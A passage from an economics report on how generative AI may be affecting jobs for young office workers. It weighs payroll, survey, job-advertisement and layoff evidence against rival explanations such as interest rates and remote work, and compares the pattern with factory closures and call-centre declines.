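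The drop in earnings doesn't contradict ADP's flat base pay, because ADP's figures for exposed jobs cover only people who got those jobs, while the graduate study includes those who ended up waiting tables. Unemployment figures also leave out these graduates, since they have work. This may partly explain why Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026.

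### Other possible causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of AI, and much else changed around 2022.

Several measures of the job market for AI-exposed work began to weaken before ChatGPT's release. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, calculated unemployment insurance claims per person in each occupation. Workers in exposed occupations usually claim much less often than workers in jobs such as construction. This gap began to narrow in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and stopped narrowing soon after it. In the paper's 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, people who graduated from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs less often than earlier classes. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, notes that earnings in the most exposed majors had also weakened before ChatGPT.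 The Harvard economist David Deming dates the fall in junior hiring to about six months before the release, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

Insurance claims are weak evidence about hiring, because new graduates often can't claim. The LinkedIn result is harder to dismiss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to it with payroll data back to 2018. Among young workers, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic and have lost about 30 points since mid-2020. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic gain by about November 2022, and the other 17 came later. So the decline began before ChatGPT, but a return to normal can't explain why it continued for more than three years after the pandemic gain was gone.

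The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes. A start in 2024 is plausible for AI, since firms needed time to change how they worked. The sudden drop in hiring that Tucker reports is harder to attribute to AI, unless employers stopped recruiting because of what they expected it to do. But Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities decided that it could automate more office work than they had thought, yet didn't change their hiring plans.

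The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and higher borrowing costs discourage hiring. Iscenko and Millet (2026) raised this objection to earlier versions of the ADP study. Frank and colleagues find that the shrinking gap in insurance claims follows the Fed's rate and that, once they account for the rate, ChatGPT's release explains almost nothing more.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and that controlling for this sensitivity barely changes their estimate. Their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on software companies. Tucker estimates that interest rate policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline to mid-2025. Rates do not explain the last year or two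 well, because they had stopped rising and then fell while the gap kept growing.

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, but leaving them out makes the ADP result only slightly smaller, and leaving out computer occupations hardly changes it. Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation, because juniors may be harder to train from a distance. The economists Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. In the ADP data, however, the link holds even among jobs that people can't easily do from home, where the exposed jobs include bank tellers, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists.

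Of the controls, education makes the most difference. The table shows how many percentage points lower job growth for 22 to 25-year-olds was in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Controls | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
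| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

The estimates in the bottom two rows are too uncertain to rule out a gap of zero at the usual statistical standard. If employers want fewer young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the pandemic's damage to their schooling, these smaller estimates are the better ones. But AI may itself be why employers want fewer graduates, and in that case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can't show which explanation is right, because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Education can't explain the whole gap, since young workers also lost ground in exposed occupations that employ few graduates.

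ADP's clients in the study are larger than average, and more of their staff have exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's figure is consistent with no gap. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps are similar, at 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the survey. The sources differ in schools, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's exposed jobs growing much faster than other jobs. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration for the 2024 survey, which explains part of the difference.

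Young people whom ADP's clients didn't hire may also have found similar work at hospitals, universities or small firms outside the sample. The 19 percent figure is probably about right for larger private employers but too high for the country as a whole.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, applied today's exposure ratings to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermath, using the same Census Bureau data as Tucker. They measured how far exposed industries fell behind others in employing 22- to 24-year-olds, then subtracted the same gap for people aged 35 to 44. The difference was about 16 percent for the recent period, 15 percent for 2001 and 18 percent for 2008–09. There was no generative AI in 2001, so young workers' employment can fall this far behind without it.

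In the earlier episodes, exposed industries cut older workers too, but since 2022 their employment of older workers has held steady or risen slightly. There has also been no recession since 2022, though hiring has been slow across the economy, and people without a job suffer first when firms stop hiring. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of young people's worsening position between April 2023 and December 2025 to a fall in job openings of all kinds.

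There is good evidence that fewer young people are getting into exposed jobs, but weaker evidence that AI is the cause. The best argument that it is the cause is that the losses are greatest among young workers in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and were still growing in mid-2026. No other single explanation accounts for all of this, although several together might account for most of it.

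### Compared with factory closures

When a factory closed, everyone in it lost their job, including people who had worked there for decades and had the most to lose. Jacobson and colleagues found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers still earned about a quarter less five years after losing their jobs. Experienced office workers have so far kept theirs. Meng and Chen point out that cutting hiring protects people who have jobs at the expense of those who don't.

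In the places that Chinese imports hit hardest, more than half of the long-run fall in factory jobs came from young people who never started factory work. Fewer young people are now starting office work too, but without the mass layoffs that factories had. The damage is also much smaller so far. American manufacturing lost a third of its jobs in ten years. In early 2026, Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas calculated that the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points if every job lost by young workers in the most exposed occupations had left someone unemployed.

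A slow decline in hiring is harder to see than a factory closure. No town loses its main employer, and the ADP gap appears in every region, though it is widest in the West and Northeast. Much of the help for displaced workers also goes only to people who have lost a job. Trade Adjustment Assistance, for example, was for people who had lost a job to imports, so a graduate who was never hired would not have qualified.

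Young workers who miss out on exposed jobs may be worse off for a long time. Brookings' *Robotization and occupational mobility* (2026) describes nineteenth-century shoemakers who lost their craft to machines and couldn't find comparable careers. Their children also did worse because they could no longer follow their fathers into the trade. Young people who would once have become telephone operators did better, since many became typists and secretaries at similar pay. Graduates from the most exposed majors have more often gone to work in restaurants and shops, which is a worse sign, but they have had less than four years to adjust, while the operators' successors had a decade or more.

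### The later supply of experienced staff

People also gain experience through entry-level jobs. Junior accountants learn by checking accounts that a senior colleague then reviews, and the firm gets useful work from them while they learn. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the routine, easily checked work that used to justify hiring juniors. If so, a firm that trains people now bears the cost of their mistakes and gets less useful work in return.

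The effect on senior staff would take years to appear. Suppose an accounting firm takes on 10 trainees a year, half of them leave, and the rest become experienced after five years and work for another 30. The firm will normally have 150 experienced accountants. If it cuts its intake to 8, that number stays the same for five years. After that, 4 people a year become experienced while 5 retire, so the firm has 145 experienced accountants ten years after the cut and 120 after 35 years.

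The firm could fill the gap by hiring from its rivals, but only if they had kept training people. Each firm has a reason to leave the training to others, since a competitor can hire the accountants it trains, so they could all end up with too few trained workers. Students are also reacting, and undergraduate enrolment in computer science fell by 8.4 percent in the year to spring 2026, according to Gioino. That will reduce the supply of programmers even if employers want more of them again.

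If the young people who weren't hired never catch up, the employment gap should move into older age groups as they age. Someone who would have started at 23 in 2023 is now about 26. In the ADP data, jobs for people aged 26 to 30 grew 5 to 7 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, although the 5-point estimate could be due to chance. This may be the first sign of the gap moving up with age, or AI may have begun to affect somewhat older workers directly.

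AI could also shorten training, as it did for the new customer-support agents whom Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied. But engineers who let AI do all the work learned little, so the outcome depends largely on whether firms use AI to teach juniors or in place of them. If firms use it in place of juniors, today's experienced workers could gain because fewer people would be able to replace them. They would gain much less if AI had by then learned to do the work that now takes years of practice.

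## Studies that find no effect, and how much job loss they rule out

Payroll records show a 19 percent gap in employment for workers in their early twenties and almost none for older workers. Other studies have found no effects on jobs, pay or unemployment. Economists call this a null result, meaning an estimate so close to zero that chance could explain the difference. A null result can mean that there was no effect or that the study was too imprecise to detect one. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, helps to distinguish these cases.

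### Danish workplaces

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers whether they use AI, whereas most studies guess this from people's occupations. With Statistics Denmark, they invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, office clerks and teachers, to take a survey in late 2024. About 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces replied. The economists then linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out.

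Chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9 percent more than similar people who didn't use them, but the gap was the same before and after ChatGPT's release. The estimates rule out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent in either direction. Daily users, people who said they saved more than an hour a day, and workers in each of the 11 occupations also did no better or worse, though the separate estimates for each occupation are much less precise.

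Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't. Total hours again differed by no more than 2 percent. Young people's share of jobs in exposed occupations has also fallen in Denmark, by about 0.6 percentage points from a base of around 8 percent, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbot adoption explains at most 0.14 points of the drop. This is probably the best evidence against blaming AI for young workers' losses, because the American payroll records don't show which firms use it.

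About 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Some had new work to do, such as checking AI drafts or, for teachers, detecting homework that AI had written. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, especially into IT support and office work, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 points faster than other workers'. That fits Autor's hope that AI will help people move into better-paid work, but people may also use chatbots more because they are new to a job.

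A comparison of users with non-users misses anything that happens to both. If Danish employers stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work, both groups of workplaces would have shrunk. Firms that never adopted AI can also lose jobs. A call centre might lose a contract because its client bought a chatbot, much as furniture makers lost orders to Chinese factories without changing anything themselves. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that the 11 occupations kept a steady 20 percent of all hours worked in Denmark, and that 99.5 percent of non-users reported no effect on their earnings. This is a good answer for employment as a whole, but a weaker one for young workers, whose falling employment still needs an explanation. The records also end before AI agents that carry out whole tasks were common in offices.

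### American surveys

The Budget Lab at Yale University regularly checks whether American jobs are changing in line with AI use. Its update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations hadn't clearly tracked AI's arrival either. An earlier Brookings review found that this mix changed about as fast in the three years after ChatGPT's release as it did after 1984, when computers were entering offices, and after 1996, when the commercial internet was arriving.

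That comparison offers limited reassurance, because office computers went on to eliminate millions of clerical jobs even though the occupational mix in 1987 showed little sign of it.

SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen slightly less for the workers most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than for the least exposed (0.85 points).

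Fairlie and Wu studied the group most likely to be harmed, people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in school. They used the monthly household survey that produces the official unemployment rate, and focused on June to August 2026 because new graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than during the rest of the year. They compared that summer with the previous four, and recent graduates with both older graduates and young people without degrees. None of the comparisons showed a significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment.

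The official unemployment rate counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu added graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points. The broader rate still showed no significant increase in 2026, but the survey includes so few graduates of that age that only a fairly large rise would be detectable. Fairlie and Wu did find some link between graduate unemployment and occupations that people can do from home. That agrees with a New York Fed analysis, described by OPB, in which remote work explained part of young graduates' unemployment and AI did not.

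### Low unemployment, few hires

Judged by layoffs, the American labour market as a whole looks calm. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers laid off about 1 percent of their staff in September, and that new claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record.

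Job growth has nearly stopped, though. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that the government cut its figures for the two previous months by 78,000. Unemployment fell only because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Economists disagreed sharply about the report. One called it "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants work has it.

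Unemployment can stay low during a hiring slump because the rate depends on both how many people lose jobs and how fast unemployed people find new ones. If 1 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and 25 percent of unemployed people find one, unemployment settles at about 3.8 percent. If job losses fall to 0.8 percent a month and the chance of finding work falls to 20 percent, unemployment settles at the same level, even though unemployed people take longer to find work.

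Some researchers think AI is reducing hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and the organisation RAISE US. The report counts about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report argues that firms never hired the missing workers, rather than dismissing them. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) uses government data and finds that, since language models arrived, workers with high exposure to AI have seen larger falls than others in their chances of finding a job or switching to a new one.

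The fall of 700,000 is the more reliable of the two white-collar figures because it doesn't depend on extending an old trend. The 1.5 million figure does, and growth only about 0.65 percent a year below the old pace for seven years would produce a gap that large. The report acknowledges that neither figure separates the effect of AI from the effects of high interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

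The most recent figures also give some evidence against office job losses. Job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, the most since May 2024, and Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, notes that finance and professional services led the increase. But openings don't always lead to hires. Hires fell by 104,000 that month to 5.4 million, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026), and the hiring rate stayed at 3.4 percent.

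### What would complete conversion look like?

*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) works out whether studies that found no effect would have detected the job losses if employers had used every hour that AI saved to cut jobs.

National surveys found that, between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed people aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI and said it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. If all the saved time became lost jobs, employment would be 1.4 to 2.2 percent lower than otherwise. With about 158 million payroll jobs, that is 2.2 to 3.5 million jobs. The higher estimates of American jobs lost to Chinese imports were 2.0 to 2.4 million over twelve years.

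An hour spent with AI saves roughly 0.36 hours of work. Meng and Chen use this figure as their benchmark for full conversion, in which all the time saved becomes job losses. Under full conversion, if people in one occupation spend 10 percentage points more of their time with AI than people in another, the first occupation loses about 3.6 percent of its jobs relative to the second.

No survey measures AI use for each occupation, so they assume that AI hours are proportional to Anthropic's usage-based exposure scores. By their figures, workers in the more exposed group spend nearly 13 percentage points more of their time using AI than workers in the comparison group. Full conversion would then leave the exposed group with about 4.6 percent fewer jobs relative to the comparison group.

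They also re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison from the household survey. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment in the exposed occupations grew 1.3 percent more than in the others, with a confidence interval from 5.0 percent less to 7.6 percent more. Dividing the 5.0 percent shortfall at the low end by the 13-point difference in AI time gives 0.39. Since this is above 0.36, the data can't rule out that every saved hour became a lost job.

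| Comparison | Job growth in exposed occupations, relative to others | Confidence interval | Largest response the data allow | Response under full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab design, 2022–2026 | +1.3% | −5.0% to +7.6% | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| The same, with the 2015–19 trend removed | +1.6% | −4.9% to +8.2% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Design by the Stanford economist Bharat Chandar, 2022–2025 | +0.6% | −4.9% to +6.3% | 0.45 | 0.35 |

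The intervals in the first two rows only just include full conversion, and a slightly more precise survey would have excluded it. Meng and Chen's earlier calculation, which used fewer simulations to compute the interval, did exclude it in the second row. The best estimates in all three rows are slightly positive, so although full conversion can't be ruled out, there is no evidence here that it happened.

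The null result rules out a job loss as large as the one in factories. Manufacturing lost about 17 percent of its jobs between 2000 and early 2004, and a relative fall of that size in the exposed occupations over the past four years would lie far outside the interval.

Meng and Chen acknowledge that several of their assumptions are shaky. They assume that the response to AI is the same in every occupation and that nothing else drove exposed and less exposed jobs apart. They also chose some of their methods after seeing the results. The assumption about hours matters most. When they compared reported AI hours across 22 broad occupational groups, hours rose with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as they had assumed. If that held for individual occupations too, the difference in AI time would be about 3 points instead of 13, and full conversion would cost the exposed group only about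 1 percent of its jobs. A survey with a margin of five or six points either way could not detect a loss that small.

Job losses could exceed even an estimate that converts all the time workers report saving into job cuts. If a company's phone system answers customers by itself, the company may need fewer agents even though no employee reports using AI. Workers may also misjudge how much time AI saves them, as the programmers in METR's study did.

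A similar calculation for the Danish study gives a slightly stronger result. Encouragement from an employer raised the share of workers who had used a chatbot from 41 to 76 percent. If users save about 3 percent of their hours, workplaces that encouraged chatbots saved about 1 percent more time than the others. The study rules out changes in total hours above 2 percent, so it too would have missed a cut in hours equal to all of that extra saved time. Its limit on young workers is tighter. Meng and Chen calculate that, if only young people's jobs disappeared, employers could have turned at most about a third of the extra saved time into lost jobs. This assumes that people who took up chatbots because of the encouragement save as much time as other users.

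The same surveys will become more informative as AI use grows. If time spent with AI doubled, full conversion would mean a gap of about 9 percent between the two groups under Meng and Chen's main assumption, which a survey as precise as today's could detect. A null result then would be much better news for office workers than the current one.

### When the factory losses became visible

How early an economist could have seen the factory decline depends on whether they looked at manufacturing's share of jobs or the number of factory jobs. The share fell for decades before the number did, so it was a poor warning of layoffs. Partial recoveries in the 1980s and 1990s then made the first losses look temporary.

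For Chinese imports, the closest match to today's studies would be a comparison of more and less exposed industries in 2000. China then supplied 2.0 percent of the manufactured goods Americans bought, less than half its share in 2007. *The China Syndrome* estimated that Chinese imports had eliminated about 1.5 million factory jobs by 2007. If losses had grown in proportion to China's share, fewer than 750,000 of those jobs would have been lost by 2000, or at most about 4 percent of factory jobs. A study as precise as the Budget Lab comparison could easily have reported no effect in 2000, although three million factory jobs disappeared within the next four years.

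The factory job losses showed up in payroll counts almost at once, but their cause was harder to identify. The United States was in recession in 2001, and economists could reasonably blame that for much of the fall. Autor, Dorn and Hanson published their comparison of local labor markets in 2013, twelve years after China joined the World Trade Organization. Economists may take as long to settle how much interest rates, the pandemic and AI have each contributed to recent office job losses.

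Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs finding that the share of Americans in routine jobs, including clerks and secretaries as well as machine operators, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never recovered. Every null result so far comes from years without a recession, when, judging by that pattern, firms were least likely to cut these jobs.

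## What firms' hiring and layoff records show

The Danish economists asked workers about AI. Researchers have also looked for signs of AI adoption in job advertisements and online career profiles, then compared staffing at firms that adopt AI and firms that don't.

### Fewer juniors at firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, searched for American firms that had advertised for workers to build generative AI into their operations. Out of 199 million job advertisements, about 603,000 contained terms such as "ChatGPT" or "prompt engineering". A language model classified about 132,000 of those as advertisements for such jobs. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had posted at least one of these. These firms made up under 4 percent of the firms in the sample but employed about 16 percent of the workers.

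Hosseini and Lichtinger counted each firm's staff from LinkedIn profiles, which the data company Revelio Labs had sorted by seniority. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters as at other firms. In early 2023 it began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was down about 9 percent relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to. They call this seniority-biased change, because it lowers demand for junior workers relative to senior ones.

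Adopting firms cut hiring rather than existing staff. Their junior employees became less likely to leave and were promoted slightly more often. In the ADP payroll data, young workers in exposed jobs also became less likely to leave. Juniors from mid-ranking universities fared worse than those from the most or least prestigious ones.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also matched the job advertisements of 1,000 firms to standard lists of tasks. After ChatGPT came out, adopters dropped AI-exposed tasks from junior advertisements more than other firms did, but not from senior ones, though the junior estimates are only marginally significant. They found little sign that tasks senior staff used to do had moved into junior jobs, the change that Autor's hope for middle-paid work depends on.

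By the study's averages, adopters employ roughly one in eight of the junior workers in the sample, so the 9 percent fall at those firms removes only a little over 1 percent of all its junior jobs. The true effect could be larger, because staff at many other firms use AI even though their employer never advertised for someone to install it. If those firms have also hired fewer juniors as a result, the comparison understates the job losses.

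### Growth elsewhere in the firm

Hampole and colleagues used career profiles to identify the AI applications that firms built between 2010 and 2023. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, Hampole's team found that demand fell for work more exposed to AI, but firms became more productive and hired for other work, so total headcount changed little. A bank that used AI to screen loan applications, for example, might need fewer clerks to check them and more staff to sell the extra loans.

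Factories that lost their customers to Chinese imports had no such offset. But growth elsewhere in the bank helps the clerk only if the clerk can sell loans. Nearly all the AI in that study also predates ChatGPT, and it mostly made predictions from data. Studies of the 2010s don't all agree. One found that firms investing in AI grew faster in sales and employment. Another, described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, found that exposed firms hired more AI specialists but fewer people overall.

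### Changes in what jobs involve

A firm can also keep advertising for accounts clerks but stop asking them to check invoices. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) tried to separate this redesign of jobs from a shift in hiring towards other jobs. They sampled 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025, used one language model to list the tasks in each, and used another to rate those tasks by the same test as Eloundou and colleagues. This gave each advertisement its own exposure score, whereas most studies give one score to a whole occupation.

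Suppose half of all job advertisements are for clerks, whose tasks are 60 percent exposed, and half are for warehouse workers, whose tasks are 10 percent exposed. Average exposure is 35 percent. If employers cut clerks to 40 percent of their advertisements, the average falls to 30 percent. It also falls to 30 percent if employers keep the old mix but remove invoice checking and similar tasks from the clerks' job, so that only 50 percent of the clerks' tasks are exposed.

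Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, shifts in hiring accounted for 52 percent of the decline and redesign for 39 percent, with the rest due to the two combined. Shifts in hiring accounted for about 71 percent of the decline for senior jobs, while redesign mattered more for junior jobs.

The redesign figure is more interesting. High interest rates could explain why firms advertised for fewer analysts and more warehouse workers, but they don't as easily explain why firms rewrote the analysts' job. Advertisements are an imperfect record of work, though, since a manager may leave out "drafting reports" and still expect the new hire to draft them.

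Job advertisements give conflicting evidence about juniors too. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study in which entry-level advertisements fell by more than 35 percent after January 2023, most steeply in exposed jobs. But Wang and colleagues report that Iscenko and Millet found junior and senior advertisements in highly exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022.

### Adopters are unusual firms

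Firms don't adopt AI at random, which weakens comparisons between adopters and other firms. The table uses Hosseini and Lichtinger's averages for 2015 to early 2025.

| | Adopters | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Employees per firm | 546 | 108 |
| Juniors as a share of staff | 41% | 55% |
| Share of juniors in highly AI-exposed jobs | 47% | 22% |
| Share of firms in information or professional services | 52% | 22% |

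Suppose a software company hired too many graduates in 2021 and stopped recruiting when interest rates rose. If it also advertised for an AI engineer in 2023, as many software companies did, the comparison would count its drop in graduate hiring as an effect of AI.

Hosseini and Lichtinger took several steps to guard against this. They compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hits the whole firm, and allowed for separate junior and senior trends in each industry. They found no sign that juniors at adopting firms respond differently to surprise changes in interest rates. When they lined firms up by the date of their first AI advertisement, junior employment showed no unusual movement in the two years before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8 percent lower after two years.

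None of these tests rules out a third cause that coincides with AI adoption. For example, a new chief executive who wants to cut costs may buy AI and stop recruiting graduates, but might have stopped recruiting them even without AI.

Junior employment at adopters also fell a little too soon for automation to explain. The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, and that the fall may be temporary if those firms expected too much of AI. They have no direct evidence of what the firms expected.

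Lodefalk et al. (2026) used Swedish records to compare occupations within the same employer, rather than across different kinds of firm. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI had fallen about 5.5 percent relative to less exposed jobs since ChatGPT's release, while employment of workers over 50 rose slightly. Because the study infers AI's role from exposure, it can't show whether the employers that cut back were using AI. In Denmark, where researchers knew which workplaces encouraged chatbot use, those workplaces had cut young people's jobs no faster than the rest.

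### Layoffs that firms blame on AI

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to a count by Goldman Sachs economists (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). American employers lay off about 1 percent of their staff, or some 1.6 million people, in an ordinary month, so companies attribute roughly three in every thousand layoffs to AI.

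Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, keeps a similar count from employers' announcements. The totals below come from Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, and the AI figures from Lichtenberg and *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) on CFi.CN, a Chinese financial news site.

| Period | All announced job cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
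| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

May and November together account for 42 percent of the year's AI cuts, so a few large announcements probably make up much of the total. The total also counts planned cuts, some of which will take years. In November, the household-goods maker Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce, which makes and ships its goods, by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, partly through automation. Some of the cuts reported as AI layoffs may therefore be a continuation of factory automation.

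Critics charge that firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Firms have good reason to do so, since investors would rather hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that it hired too many people or is losing customers. Announced cuts for all reasons fell 41 percent from 2025 to 2026, while those attributed to AI rose 160 percent. This is only weak evidence that firms are relabelling ordinary layoffs, because more than half of the overall fall came from government agencies, which had made very large cuts in 2025. Challenger and the data company Lightcast suggest a sensible test, which is to check whether the employer's plan names the work that AI will change (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026).

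AI can also cause layoffs without doing anyone's job, because companies may cut staff to pay for it. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that the money for those jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the people. Companies worldwide are spending over $1 trillion on AI this year, and some of that has to come out of other spending. Workers dismissed for this reason are still displaced, but their tasks remain, and their employers may later need people to do them again.

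Layoff counts also miss jobs that firms leave unfilled, which account for most of the change found in the adoption studies. In June, Goldman used a model to estimate the net loss in AI-affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month, more than twice the rate of announced AI layoffs. American factories lost an average of about 48,000 jobs a month between 2000 and early 2010. Goldman's estimate is based partly on weaker job growth in industries that use more AI, so it too may reflect other problems at technology companies.

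Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off clerks could do them.

### Call centres

Call centres are the office workplaces most like factories. Many people do similar, closely measured work on one site, and companies have been moving that work to cheaper countries for decades. Customer support is also one of the first jobs that firms have tried to hand over to AI.

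Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. The company compared headcount with a year earlier at 70 quarter-ends since 2009. Headcount had fallen only at the latest eight, and the most recent drop was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in line with other office jobs until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. A general slump in office work is therefore unlikely to explain the change, at least in those countries.

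Most people who leave don't move up to better-paid jobs. In the middle-income countries, only 10.8 percent of those who change jobs go into technical support, software and similar work, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. These figures include people who left by choice, so they don't measure what workers lose when they are laid off.

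In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026), which suspects the true fall is closer to 10 percent. The magazine puts annual staff turnover at 30 to 45 percent and says employers still need to fill more than 750,000 vacancies a year. The official decline of 106,000 jobs is therefore less than two months' worth of normal hiring. A centre with 100 agents that loses 30 a year can shrink by a tenth by replacing only 20 of them.

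Employers seem to be pausing customer service hiring more often than they are cutting staff. Outsource Accelerator, a trade news site, describes a survey in which half of customer service managers had paused hiring or planned to within 18 months. Only 20 percent had cut staff because of AI, according to a December 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, cited by the consultancy DMG Consulting. DMG adds that some firms that cut agents in expectation of automation are now quietly hiring replacements, which gives some support to the idea that firms have acted on hopes about AI. According to Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market*, American advertisements for customer service jobs are about 10 percent below their pre-pandemic level, while advertisements overall are above it, and pay growth has stalled since May 2025.

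By contrast, contact-centre and business-process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to industry figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The country is one of the biggest destinations for outsourced calls.

These figures are compatible with Revelio's. The Philippine total includes back-office work as well as calls, and it covers 2025, before Revelio's steepest fall. The Philippines can also take a larger share of a shrinking market, and AI may help it do so by making language less of a barrier. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is easier to trade. An early AI translation tool on the shopping site eBay raised international exports by 17.5 percent. An American agent could therefore lose a job to a worker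 in Manila who uses AI, because of both offshoring and automation.

Factory workers faced the same mixture, but plant closures did lasting damage to the pay of long-serving workers, while most call-centre agents leave within a few years and have much less to lose. When call centres shrink, the people who would have been hired next are harmed more than current agents. Revelio notes that in poorer countries, call centres were one of the most reliable ways into formal office work, and the International Labour Organization says that women and young people there depend heavily on such entry-level jobs.

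The Philippines may be the country most like a factory town. Its outsourcing industry employs about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, much of it from foreign clients who could switch to software without closing anything at home. The industry has lowered its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million, though the old target would have required growth of 9.6 percent a year, far above the 3.7 percent it achieved in 2025. American proposals to discourage offshoring, including a bill in Congress to keep call centres in the United States, may also make clients hold back. If Philippine hiring slows, economists will have to separate the effect of those proposals from the effect of AI, much as they had to separate the effects of imports and machines on American factory jobs.

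## Projections of how many office jobs could go, and how fast

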